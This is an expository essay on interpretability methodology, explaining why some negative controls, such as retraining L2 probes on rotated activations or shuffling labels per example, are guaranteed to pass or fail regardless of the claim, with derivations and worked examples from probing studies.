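# Negative Controls in Interpretability That Cannot Fail by Construction

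## What a negative control has to be able to show

Interpretability research tries to work out which facts about an input a neural network represents, where, and in what form. Its findings usually rest on a measurement, such as how well a simple classifier recovers a fact from the network's internal numbers, and that measurement can be high for reasons unrelated to the claim. Researchers therefore run negative controls, which are comparison runs where the claimed effect should be absent if the claim is right. They report these beside the main result, and readers tend to treat a control that shows no effect as evidence for the claim.

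Some negative controls are vacuous because the mathematics of the method or the layout of the data fixes their result in advance, whether the claim is true or false. Spotting one takes some knowledge of how the measurements work.

### Activations, probes and rotations

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, or vector, called the network's activation at that layer for that input. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, keep a vector called the residual stream for every token (a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image). Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes video and text, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token. "Layer 0" means the state before any layer has run, when the residual stream contains only the token's embedding, the vector that first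 represents it.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on these activations to predict a property of the input. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. The network stays frozen, so a probe that predicts well on new inputs shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the property. A common metric is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Ties count half, so a probe that gives every example the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance.

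Suppose a toy layer has two units. A sentence with a plural subject produces the activation (5, 0), and a sentence with a singular subject produces (0, 5). A probe with weights 1 and −1 scores them 5 and −5. Multiplying both activations by the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) changes the plural activation to (3, 4) and the singular one to (−4, 3). This is a rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles, so both vectors still have length 5 and the distance between them is still about 7.1. The rotation destroys the meaning of the separate units, because the first unit was active only for plurals and now both units are active for both sentences. However, a probe with new weights of 1.4 and 0.2 would still produce the scores 5 and −5.

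Whether that loss matters depends on whether the network's native axes were special. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such special axes a privileged basis. They contrast this with a case where one applies a random invertible matrix to a model's word embeddings and the inverse matrix to the weights that read them. The model behaves exactly as before even though its axes have changed, so the old axes can't have been special. They give the residual stream as an example of a basis that isn't privileged. Applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately breaks this symmetry and gives features some incentive to line up with the units.

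A probe's score means little without a control to compare it with. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has seen a benchmark's test items, restates the reason, which is that an expressive enough probe can recover any property computable from the input.

### What it means for a control to fail

*The controls that got out of control* defines two kinds of laboratory control. A negative control should stay unaffected by whatever the experiment varies, often because the experimenter has left out the treatment or a crucial ingredient. A positive control applies a treatment with a known effect, to check that the experiment can detect an effect. A negative control fails when it shows the effect anyway.

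*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis returned brain regions that predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because it tested a great many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The salmon was a good control because a sound analysis would have found nothing in it, so the positive result exposed the error.

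In epidemiology, a negative control variable must have no causal connection with the variable of interest, and the same hidden bias must be able to affect it. Marc Lipsitch and co-authors published this framework in 2010, and *Negative controls and how to use them*, a recent guidance paper, still follows it. Suppose a study finds that older people who had a flu vaccine die less often in winter. The vaccine may have saved them, or healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated. A flu vaccine does not strengthen bones, so the researcher also compares rates of broken hips. If the vaccinated group breaks fewer hips too, the control has failed, and better general health probably accounts for some of the lower death rate.

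The requirement about bias is easier to forget than the requirement of no causal connection. An outcome that general health could never influence would show no association in any such study, however biased the study was. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* cites a definition of the placebo test, a closely related method from economics and political science, that includes both requirements. Under that definition, the researcher looks for an association that should be absent if the design's assumptions hold but might be present if they do not.

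Even a control that meets both requirements can mislead. *Negative controls*, a methods paper on their caveats, points out that two opposite biases can cancel and leave a near-null result. More data will not fix this lack of sensitivity, because the biases cancel at any sample size, but a different control may. If the method determines the control's result in advance, the control has no sensitivity to whether the claim is true.

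### The test for vacuity

Call the claim H and the control's result C. By Bayes' rule, the odds on H after seeing C are the odds before, multiplied by the ratio

P(C given H) / P(C given not H).

A clean control result, C, supports a claim, H, only if C is more probable when H is true than when H is false. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, their ratio is 3, and even odds on H become three to one. If they are 0.9 and 0.85, the ratio is about 1.06, so the control is hardly worth running. If the method guarantees C, both probabilities are 1 and the odds do not change.

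The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo reaches the same verdict from a rival theory of evidence. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions for data to warrant a hypothesis. The hypothesis must agree with the data, and, with high probability, it would not have passed the test so well if it were false. Mayo's earlier essay, *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014), applies this to the pressure tests on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, where workers kept lowering the pressure until the well passed. If readings that good would appear 80 percent of the time even with a dangerous leak, the claim of safety has passed with a severity of only 0.2. With a forced control, the severity is zero, because the control would come out clean every time even if the claim were false. A forced control also fails the agreement condition, since Mayo counts data as fitting a hypothesis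 only if the hypothesis makes them more probable than its denial does.

The two theories disagree about controls that are not vacuous. Mayo rejects the likelihood ratio as a sufficient measure of evidence, partly because it ignores how the researcher arrived at the result. A researcher who tries ten controls and reports only the clean one gets the same ratio for it as a researcher who planned only that control. Mayo also objects that the ratio depends on which rival hypothesis is chosen. A single white swan favours "90 percent of swans are white" over "all swans are black" by an infinite factor, yet it barely tests the 90 percent figure. Similarly, a control can rule out one alternative explanation of a probe's score and leave three others untested. A control therefore needs a ratio different from 1, but that alone is not enough.

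### Forced nulls and forced matches

Vacuous controls take two forms. The first is the forced null, in which the method guarantees that the control shows no effect. The researcher reports an effect in the real run and chance performance in the control. The contrast looks impressive, but the control would have performed at chance for any network.

In a forced match, the method guarantees that the control reproduces the original result. A researcher who presents the match as evidence that the finding is robust to the change is relying on a test that could not have failed. The match is also misleading as a negative control, where the score should drop, because it would count against the claim whether the claim was true or false.

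*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives a clear example of a forced match. The experiment fitted a linear map from the activations of one Pythia language model to those of another, and the map was claimed to pair corresponding states. One measure of success was linear CKA, a standard score for how similar two sets of activations are. The experimenters then composed the map with a random rotation to break the correspondence. CKA could not change, because it is computed from the two sets of activations alone, without the map. R², which measures how well the map predicts held-out activations, fell to about −0.96, far worse than guessing the mean. A rule that accepted a map if either score exceeded 0.5 accepted 12 of 20 null evaluations. Another test disturbed one model, used the map to carry the disturbance to the other, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs.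 It rejected every null and accepted the genuine map in all four configurations.

The same paper gives a physics example in which an empty answer passes a reasonable test. A simplified description of a dynamical system should predict its own future. A description that maps every state to zero does this perfectly, since zero stays zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, and the five exceptions were numerical accidents. Scoring it on trajectories that weren't used for fitting, normally a good safeguard against self-deception, made no difference.

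Whether a control is vacuous depends on the claim it is used to test. The unchanged CKA score is worthless for judging the map, but it is a good measure of whether the two sets of activations have a similar overall shape. Rotating activations guarantees a match for a retrained linear probe, but the same rotation can test a claim about native axes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends random rotations, shuffled labels and randomized weights in a single list of null models, and adds that different nulls answer different questions and that authors should report which they chose. That remark deserves more prominence than the list, because for some questions a null on the list can produce only one result.

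### A control battery, taken apart

Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, ran controls that include most of these cases, and they label most of them candidly. They study models that answer questions about video. Asked what object a person will pick up, such a model can make a plausible guess before the hand has moved. They claim that the model's activations nevertheless carry a signal of "evidence readiness", meaning whether the frames shown so far contain the evidence needed to answer the question. The readiness labels come from timestamps in the datasets and do not depend on the model's answers. On one shared set of video windows, linear probes at the final prompt token reached an AUROC between 0.733 and 0.905 in seven models.

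The most conventional control in the battery runs the same probe at layer 0, where its AUROC at the final token is exactly 0.500. No layer has run at that point, so the probe's input is only the embedding of the prompt's last token, which is the same on every row for a given question, whatever the video contains. With identical inputs, the probe cannot distinguish ready from not ready. This is a forced null, and Ben-Ami and colleagues write that it "cannot fail and should never be offered as evidence on its own". However, they also use the 0.500 as the starting point of their curve of AUROC against depth, from which they conclude that the signal appears only after vision and language interact. The starting point does not support that conclusion, because the embedding of a text token could not have contained information about the video.

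By contrast, a probe could well succeed in the layer-0 control at the image tokens, because those embeddings already carry visual information and ready and not-ready windows usually contain different pictures. When the not-ready windows came only from before the evidence, this visual baseline scored 0.686 to 0.819 across the models. In that sample every ready window is late and every not-ready window is early, and elapsed time alone predicted the label at 0.950. When not-ready windows came from both sides of the evidence, elapsed time dropped to 0.527 and the visual baseline to between 0.579 and 0.683. The baseline's drop of more than 0.1 shows that this control can pick up a signal. Ben-Ami and colleagues treat the baseline as a level that the main probe has to exceed. The main probe does so in all seven models, which is evidence against the idea that readiness is simply visible in the raw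 image features.

Their shuffled-label control permutes the readiness labels within groups and trains the probe again. It scored close to 0.500, the chance value, on most of the datasets, but 0.578 on one that combines four video sources. The share of ready examples in that dataset runs from 0.573 in one source to 0.903 in another. Shuffling within groups preserves those shares, so a probe that picks up only the source can still beat chance. With two equally large sources at those two rates, perfect knowledge of the source would give an AUROC of about 0.71. The main result on that dataset, 0.827, should therefore be compared with 0.578. Assuming a baseline of 0.500 would have overstated the effect by nearly a third.

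### Why run a control with a known answer

A forced value can still be used to check the pipeline. If the theoretical value is 0.500 and the computed value is 0.53, no fact about the network can explain the gap, so the error must be in the code, the data or the theory. For the claim "this pipeline works as intended", the ratio is not 1, because many bugs would change the number.

Ben-Ami and colleagues found two such disturbances. Layer 0 at the answer-option tokens should also score 0.500, and it does when every question has the same number of options. In two pools that mix two-option and four-option questions, it scored 0.507 and 0.485 because the vector there indicated how many options the question had. The second, much larger deviation came from an experiment that asked two questions about identical frames, one labeled "ready" and the other "not ready". The visual layer-0 control scored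 0.069, which is as far below chance as 0.931 is above it. Cross-validation had put the two members of a pair in different folds, so a probe could train on frames labeled "ready" and then be tested on the same frames labeled "not ready". When both members were in the same fold, the score returned to 0.500.

Forcing can be more valuable when a researcher arranges the data so that a rival explanation has to score at chance. Ben-Ami and colleagues built 1,208 "crossed quads" that do this. Each quad combines two questions about one video with two windows from it. Window 1 contains the evidence for question 1 and none for question 2, and window 2 does the reverse. All four combinations enter the dataset, so each window appears once as ready and once as not ready. Any quantity that depends on the video alone, such as brightness, motion or elapsed time, has some value a for window 1 and b for window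 2. The ready examples therefore have the values a and b, and so do the not-ready examples. Comparing every ready value with every not-ready value gives two ties, one win and one loss, so the AUROC is 0.5 whatever a and b are.

Running a brightness probe on these quads and reporting its 0.500 would again be a wiring check and nothing more. The guarantee matters for a different number, the 0.727 that the readiness probe scored on the same quads. If that probe were responding only to the video, it would have had to score 0.500, so the 0.727 rules the explanation out. The layout does the same to a probe that responds only to the question, since each question also appears once under each label. To measure what is left, Ben-Ami and colleagues write s for the probe's readiness score and compute

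[s(window 1, question 1) − s(window 1, question 2)] − [s(window 2, question 1) − s(window 2, question 2)].

Any fixed preference for a window or for a question cancels out of this expression. Its average was 0.429, with a confidence interval from 0.378 to 0.482. Changing the question while keeping the frames identical reversed the probe's ranking in 66.1 percent of cases. The design does not rule out a probe that registers a loose match between the words of the question and whatever is on screen, without representing whether the evidence is sufficient. Such a match would also depend on both the window and the question, so the subtraction would not remove it.

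## Why rotating the activations cannot change a linear probe

In the toy layer with singular and plural subjects, after we rotated the activations and gave the probe new weights, its scores were still 5 and −5. The same thing happens with the most common kind of linear probe for any activations, labels and rotation. A researcher who rotates a layer's activations, retrains the probe and reports the same accuracy has therefore run a forced match.

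### The derivation

Write w for a linear probe's weights and w·x for the score it gives an activation x. Training usually looks for the weights that minimize

loss(w) + λ‖w‖².

The loss measures how badly the scores fit the labels, and it depends on the weights only through the scores. Squared error gives ridge regression, and the logistic loss gives logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no labels. The second term is an L2 penalty, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is a positive number that sets how strongly training discourages large weights.

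Now replace every activation x with Rx, where R is a rotation matrix. Rotation matrices satisfy RᵀR = I, so for any weights w

(Rw)·(Rx) = wᵀRᵀRx = w·x, and ‖Rw‖² = wᵀRᵀRw = ‖w‖².

On the rotated activations, the weights Rw produce the same scores that w produced on the originals, with the same penalty. Every weight vector for the rotated data equals Rw for exactly one w, so if ŵ minimizes the original objective, Rŵ minimizes the new one. Both losses have a single minimum when λ is above zero, so retraining gives Rŵ. A held-out activation that is also rotated by R gets the score (Rŵ)·(Rx) = ŵ·x, so accuracy, AUROC and every other metric that depends on the scores do not change.

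For example, take x = (3, 1) and w = (1, −2). The score is 3 − 2 = 1 and the penalty term is 1 + 4 = 5. A 90-degree rotation sends (a, b) to (−b, a), so x becomes (−1, 3) and w becomes (2, 1). The score is still −2 + 3 = 1, and the penalty term is still 4 + 1 = 5.

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) gives the standard definition of this property. A learning algorithm is rotationally invariant if applying the same rotation to the training inputs and the test example leaves its prediction unchanged. Ng proved that L2-penalized logistic regression is rotationally invariant. This still holds with an intercept, the constant that many probes add to every score, because the rotation doesn't affect it. Some writers call such an algorithm rotation-equivariant instead, because its weights rotate with the data.

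### Probes with no penalty, and probes that stop early

Without the penalty, the guarantee covers any invertible linear transformation, not only rotations. If A is an invertible matrix, the weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw give Ax the same score that w gave x. For example, multiplying the first unit by 10 turns (3, 1) into (30, 1), and changing the probe's weights from (1, −2) to (0.1, −2) keeps the score at 1. The sum of squared weights falls from 5 to 4.01, so an L2 penalty would differ between the two problems. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, proved the general result for any model that begins by multiplying its input by a learned matrix, as most neural networks do. They assume that the loss has a unique minimum. Adding an L2 penalty narrows the guarantee to rotations and reflections.

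That assumption often fails in probing. With 4,096 units and 1,000 training examples, infinitely many weight vectors usually fit the training data perfectly, and least-squares software typically returns the shortest. Rotations preserve length, unlike stretches, so the guarantee here covers only rotations.

Many researchers train probes by gradient descent and stop before reaching the minimum. Rotating the activations does not change these probes' predictions either, provided training starts at zero. The gradient of the logistic loss is the sum over examples of (p − y)x, where p is the probe's predicted probability and y is the label. Rotating the activations and the weights together leaves every p unchanged, so the gradient rotates too. The first step from zero therefore rotates, and so does every later step. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved that the whole training path rotates for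 gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*.

Brugiapaglia and colleagues showed that when a probe starts from random weights, its predictions have the same probability distribution before and after the rotation, as long as the starting weights favor no direction. Independent normal draws of equal variance meet this condition. The result also covers probes with hidden layers. Rotating the activations may slightly change such a probe's predictions, but only as changing the random seed would.

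The invariance can be useful when nobody presents it as a test. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, study methods that extract a few directions from high-dimensional data and test whether those directions together predict an outcome. They prove that an analyst can rotate the directions among themselves, perhaps to make them easier to name, without changing the held-out predictions from an ordinary least-squares refit or any test statistic that depends only on those predictions. However, they warn that a joint result doesn't show that each rotated axis predicts the outcome, even if the axes are easy to name.

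### Rotating the activations under an old probe

This assumes that the researcher retrains the probe after the rotation. If the researcher keeps the old weights, the probe's scores can change, which can look like strong evidence. In the example above, the old weights (1, −2) give the rotated activation (−1, 3) a score of −7 instead of 1.

The old probe now computes w·(Rx), which equals (Rᵀw)·x. This is equivalent to leaving the activations alone and replacing the trained probe with one that points in a random direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a fixed direction and a random one is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the two probes are typically nearly orthogonal.

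The old weights' AUROC on the rotated activations averages exactly 0.5 over random draws of R, for every network and every label. A uniformly random R is as likely to be drawn as −R, and replacing one with the other reverses the probe's ranking, which turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. A single draw can differ from 0.5, particularly if the label accounts for much of the variation in the activations. In the two-unit toy layer, the old weights score the rotated plural −1 and the rotated singular −7, so the ranking is preserved, although a cutoff at zero would classify both as singular.

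Readers can therefore conclude little from a report that accuracy "collapsed when we rotated the activations" unless they know whether the probe was trained before the rotation. If it was, the collapse was close to certain and is no evidence that the network's axes are special.

### What breaks the symmetry

The derivation fails when some part of the training handles the units one at a time. The clearest example is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares and pushes many of them to exactly zero. Rotating w = (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). Its L2 penalty is still 1, but its L1 penalty rises from 1 to 1.41. Because rotation raises the L1 penalty on a solution that relied on a single unit, the retrained probe may settle on a different solution. Brugiapaglia and colleagues note that reordering the units still changes nothing.

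Standardization is easier to overlook because it often sits in the preprocessing code. It subtracts each unit's mean, which is harmless, and then divides by each unit's standard deviation. Suppose two independent units have standard deviations of 10 and 1. Standardizing gives both a standard deviation of 1. If the researcher first rotates them by 45 degrees, both new coordinates have a standard deviation of about 7.1. Dividing by 7.1 leaves the original directions with standard deviations of 1.41 and 0.14, still a ratio of ten to one. To get the same contribution from the weaker direction as from the stronger one, a probe with an L2 penalty now needs a weight ten times as large, which incurs a hundred times the penalty. A probe without a penalty is unaffected if its optimum is unique, since rescaling the units is an invertible map.

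Adam, the optimizer used to train most neural networks, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. The direction of the first step therefore depends almost entirely on the gradient's signs. A gradient of (−2, −1) moves the weights in the direction (1, 1). Rotating that gradient by 45 degrees gives about (−0.71, −2.12), and Adam again moves in the direction (1, 1), but rotating the original step would give (0, 1.41). If training continues to the single minimum of a penalized objective, the runs with and without rotation reach equivalent probes, so the difference matters mostly when training stops early.

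An experiment by Brugiapaglia and colleagues suggests that the effect of Adam can be too small to notice. They trained networks to distinguish words with two identical letters, such as AA, from words with two different letters, such as AG, and left Y and Z out of training. One encoding gave each letter its own unit, and another was a random rotation of the first. Across 40 repetitions with Adam, the networks failed to rate YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY with both encodings. They partly succeeded with a third encoding that was not a rotation of the others, so the task was not impossible. The comparison is crude because small differences between the first two encodings may not show when the networks fail completely on both.

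Dropout on the probe's inputs also breaks the symmetry, because it sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. If one unit carries the whole signal and each unit has a 50% chance of being dropped, the signal vanishes half of the time. After a 45-degree rotation, two units share the signal, so it vanishes completely only a quarter of the time.

A change in a probe's score after a rotation can be evidence about the network only once it has been traced to the probe's training. If the probe should be invariant, a change beyond rounding error points to a bug or a forgotten step such as standardization. If the probe has an L1 penalty, the change may well reflect something about the native axes, so such probes can be used to test those axes.

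### What an invariant probe gives up

Ng studied the drawbacks of rotational invariance. In one experiment, a single input determined the odds of the label, and Ng trained logistic regression on 100 examples with up to 1,000 inputs. With an L1 penalty, the error stayed low as inputs were added. With an L2 penalty, it rapidly approached 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. Ng also proved that the number of examples an L1 probe needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs. For any rotationally invariant method, some problem with one relevant input requires a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the total number of inputs.

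More data doesn't fully remove the gap. Ghosh and colleagues consider n examples with d inputs each, where n is larger than d, only s of the inputs matter, and the labels are drawn at random from the true probabilities. Any rotation-invariant method then has an excess loss of at least the order of (d − 1)/n. They break the invariance by writing each weight as a product of two trainable numbers, and show that gradient descent with well-chosen early stopping can then reach the order of s log(d)/n. In their simulation with 50 inputs, 5 of them relevant, and 1,000 examples, the factored version also had the lower validation error.

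*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) proves that, if the inputs have no preferred direction, a rotation-invariant algorithm has the same expected loss on every rotated version of a problem, so it does equally well whether the label depends on one unit or on an even mixture of all of them. An L2 probe is rotation-invariant, so its score cannot support the claim that a network stores a fact in a particular unit. Rotating the activations and retraining the probe doesn't add that evidence.

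### Which other methods have the same property

Rotating the activations forces matching results for many tools besides linear probes. Ng lists several of the classifiers in the table below, and the other rows follow from the same algebra. In every row, the researcher rotates the activations and then reruns the method from scratch.

| Method | What happens after a rotation |
|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression, no penalty | Same predictions, and also under any invertible map if the optimum is unique |
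| Ridge regression, L2-penalized logistic regression | Same predictions |
| Support vector machine with a linear, polynomial or Gaussian kernel | Same predictions |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Components rotate; variance explained stays the same |
| Representational similarity analysis | Same result with Euclidean or cosine distance; correlation distance can change |
| Linear CKA | Same score |
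| Alignment search with a freely learned rotation | Same best attainable score; the optimizer may find a different one |
| Sparse autoencoder | Same best attainable objective; the optimizer may find a different dictionary |
| L1-penalized probe | Score can change |
| Decision tree that splits on single units | Score can change |
| Selection of the best single unit | Score can change |

PCA finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and these rotate with the data. Ng adds the condition that nobody rescales the units beforehand, for the same reason as with standardization.

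Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by checking whether the same pairs of inputs are close together in both. Linear CKA, the similarity score from the Pythia example, also depends only on comparisons between inputs. A rotation preserves every inner product and distance, so it changes neither result unless the representational similarity analysis uses correlation distance. That measure first subtracts each activation's mean over its units, which depends on the axes. For example, the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a correlation of −1, but rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3) and (−3, 1), whose correlation is +1.

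An alignment search looks for a rotation Q of the activations after which certain coordinates correspond to variables in a proposed algorithm. If Q works on the original activations x, then QRᵀ works on the control's rotated activations Rx, since QRᵀRx = Qx. The search covers all rotations, so it can undo any rotation the control applies.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to write activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its usual penalty depends on how many dictionary entries are used or how strongly, not on the network's own units, so rotating the whole dictionary with the data leaves the objective unchanged. However, researchers commonly train SAEs with Adam, so training on rotated activations may not produce a rotated copy of the original dictionary.

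The last three rows differ because their methods refer to individual units. If one unit tracks a property perfectly, a rotation spreads that property over many units, so the best single unit predicts it less well.

### A significance test that can never reject

A forced match can do more harm inside a formal test, where it comes out as a p-value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes testing an interpretability finding by comparing it with null models that lack the mechanism in question. The researcher computes a statistic T on the real network, repeats the analysis on B random null models, and calculates

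p = (1 + number of null models with T at least as large as the observed T) / (B + 1).

The added 1 keeps the rate of false rejections at or below the chosen level for any B. With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which occurs when the real network beats them all.

The paper names test accuracy as a possible statistic for probes and random orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections) as a possible source of null models. Each item is reasonable, but together they determine the answer. Suppose an L2 probe is 90 percent accurate and the researcher retrains it on 20 random rotations of the same activations. All 20 retrained probes are also 90 percent accurate. Ties count, so

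p = (1 + 20) / (20 + 1) = 1.

In general, p = (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1. A probe with 55 percent accuracy and a perfect probe would both get this p-value. The guarantee about false rejections still holds, but only because the test never rejects anything.

The test would be worse if the researcher counted only null models that strictly exceed the observed value. The count would then be zero and p would be 1/21 for every network, so every finding would look significant at the 0.05 level. For a continuous statistic such as R², rounding error in the last decimal places can break the ties at random, and the p-value then depends on that error.

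The formula is sound. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki use one of the same form, but they create the null cases by permuting the outcomes, which breaks the link between outcomes and data, so their statistic can fall. They treat rotation as a harmless change of coordinates.

In its own probing experiments, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares trained networks with networks that have random weights and never uses the rotation null. It also warns that different nulls suit different questions, and gives rotation invariance as an example of a symmetry that an explanation might legitimately have. The risk comes from its practical advice, which recommends random rotations of the residual stream at the studied layer as a null that takes little compute, but does not say which statistics the rotations can affect.

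Rotating that layer's activations inside a running network will generally change the network's output, because later layers keep their weights and read the same coordinates, which now hold different mixtures of the original values. Statistics based on the output or on later activations can therefore change, but an L2 probe retrained at the rotated layer will still give the same predictions.

### Random projection to fewer dimensions

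A related control multiplies the activations by a random matrix that has fewer outputs than inputs. This can discard information and so change the retrained probe's score. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) used such a control in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, a study of how language models assign responsibility and blame. They trained L2-penalized logistic probes to predict five properties of a person in a story, including whether the person acted intentionally and whether they had a duty to prevent the harm. For the control, they reduced each activation to 64 numbers with a random matrix and trained the same kind of probe on the result.

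The full probes generally did better than the projected ones across five models. Yu and colleagues describe the control as "a compression comparison, not a label-independent chance baseline", and two simple calculations support that description. Suppose the activations in a dataset vary in no more than 64 directions. A random projection to 64 dimensions then almost surely keeps all the information, so a probe trained without a penalty loses no accuracy. Now suppose that two classes differ along one direction of a 4,096-unit layer and that all directions are equally noisy. If the class averages are four standard deviations apart, an ideal probe is about 98 percent accurate. The projection multiplies that separation by √(64/4096), or one eighth, which leaves half a standard deviation and lowers the best possible accuracy to about 60 percent.

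The label could be equally easy to read from the full activations in both cases. The results differ because of how the rest of the activation varies, so a drop after projection does not show that the network represents the property in any special way. The projected probe also has far fewer weights to fit, so with little training data it may overfit less and score higher than the full probe. Yu and colleagues used shuffled labels as a chance baseline, and those probes stayed near 50 percent.

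## Shuffled labels and control tasks

A researcher can also randomize the labels instead of changing the activations. Whether this control can fail depends on how the researcher assigns them. If each word gets one random label and keeps it in every sentence, a probe can memorize those labels and score well on new text. But no probe can predict the labels of new examples when every example gets its own random label, so the average score is at chance whatever the network represents. Researchers often call both versions a "control task", although only the one with a fixed label per word measures how much a probe can memorize.

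### One random label per word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method to address a problem in part-of-speech tagging, the task of marking each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Many words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe could score well by identifying the word from its activation and reproducing its tag from training, even if the network represented nothing about grammar.

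To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, with the same tag frequencies as in the real data. "Dog", for example, might get the tag for adverbs. Every occurrence of a word carries the same random tag, in both the training and test text. They trained the same type of probe on the same activations with these labels, and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Both tasks use the same 45 tags, so the number of possible answers can't explain a difference between the scores.

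Random tags follow no pattern, so a probe has to learn them word by word and can't learn the tag of a word that never occurred in training. This limits control accuracy. If 95 percent of the words in the test text also occurred in training, and guessing gets 20 percent of the others right, a probe that memorized every tag in training scores 95 + 1 = 96 percent.

Hewitt and Liang's other task was dependency edge prediction, finding the word that a given word grammatically depends on. The answer is a position in the sentence, so longer sentences have more possible answers. They therefore randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word.

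The probes were trained on the first contextual layer of ELMo, an early language model that computes a vector for each word in the context of its sentence. They had either 1,000 hidden units or weight matrices of rank up to 1,000, and none used dropout.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
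| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(A bilinear probe is the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words. The paper's running text gives its selectivity as 16.7, but that is the result with dropout.)

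On part of speech, adding the hidden layer raised the real score by 0.1 points and the control score by 21.6 points. The control score ranged from 71.2 to 93.2 on the same activations, so the control can produce different results. On dependency edges, one network scored higher on the random rules than on real grammar. Selectivity can't be compared between the two tasks, because learning one of three rules for each word is easier than learning one of 45 tags.

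Hewitt and Liang also used the control score to choose better probes. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the control task from 92.8% to 80.6%, but lowered accuracy on the real task only from 97.3% to 97.2%. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize a probe, slightly raised the one-hidden-layer network's control accuracy, to 93.4%.

### How far a low control score goes

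A low control score makes it less likely that the probe got its real score by memorizing arbitrary word-tag pairs. But real tags aren't arbitrary. A network might give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence, with nouns in one region and verbs in another. A linear probe could learn the boundary and tag most words correctly, yet do badly on random tags, which would be mixed within each region. The probe's selectivity would be high even though the network represented nothing about the sentence. High selectivity is therefore not evidence that a network works out a word's part of speech from context.

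The control score also depends on the network, because the probe has to identify each word from its activation, and some activations make this easier than others. Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task, which is true in the sense that the network contains no information about the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the same methods were applied to a randomly initialized model.

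Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes on two ELMo layers. Part-of-speech accuracy was 97.2 on the first layer and 96.6 on the second, which suggests that the first represents part of speech slightly better. But selectivity, which is real accuracy minus control accuracy, was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, so probes there may rely on it more. That is plausible, but selectivity rose only because control accuracy fell by 6 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6. A layer that had simply lost information about word identity could produce the same pattern. The comparison shows that the small gap in accuracy is weak evidence for the first layer, but it doesn't establish that the second is better.

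### One random label per example

Now suppose that the researcher shuffles the labels of individual examples, trains a probe on some of them and scores it on the others. Once training is over, the probe's answer for a held-out example is settled, and the shuffled label of that example is independent of it. If there are K equally common classes, the answer matches the label with probability 1/K. This holds for a linear probe or a huge network, and for activations that encode everything about the input or nothing. Selectivity then becomes

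accuracy on the real labels − 1/K,

which is accuracy minus a constant. It ranks probes and layers exactly as accuracy does.

When classes are unequal, accuracy on shuffled labels depends only on how often the probe gives each answer. If 90 percent of examples are positive, a probe that always answers "positive" scores 90 percent, while one that answers "positive" at random 90 percent of the time scores 82 percent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). AUROC averages 0.5 in both cases.

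Consider a linear probe with 1,000 training examples and 4,096 units. Put the activations in the rows of a matrix X and the labels, coded as 1 and −1, in a vector y. As long as no activation is a weighted sum of the others, the weights

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

give Xw = y, so the probe reproduces every training label, whatever the labels are. It has memorized the shuffled training set perfectly. On 1,000 held-out examples with balanced shuffled labels it still averages 50 percent, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. A probe that reads a single unit and can memorize almost nothing also averages 50 percent. If both score 90 percent on the real labels, both have a "selectivity" of 40 points, even though the control was supposed to tell them apart.

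The difference between the probes would show in their scores if every occurrence of a word had the same random label. Suppose the 1,000 training examples are ten occurrences each of 100 words. If the word can be identified from the activations, the large probe can learn all 100 labels and apply them to new occurrences, so it could score close to 100 percent, while the single-unit probe would stay much nearer to 50.

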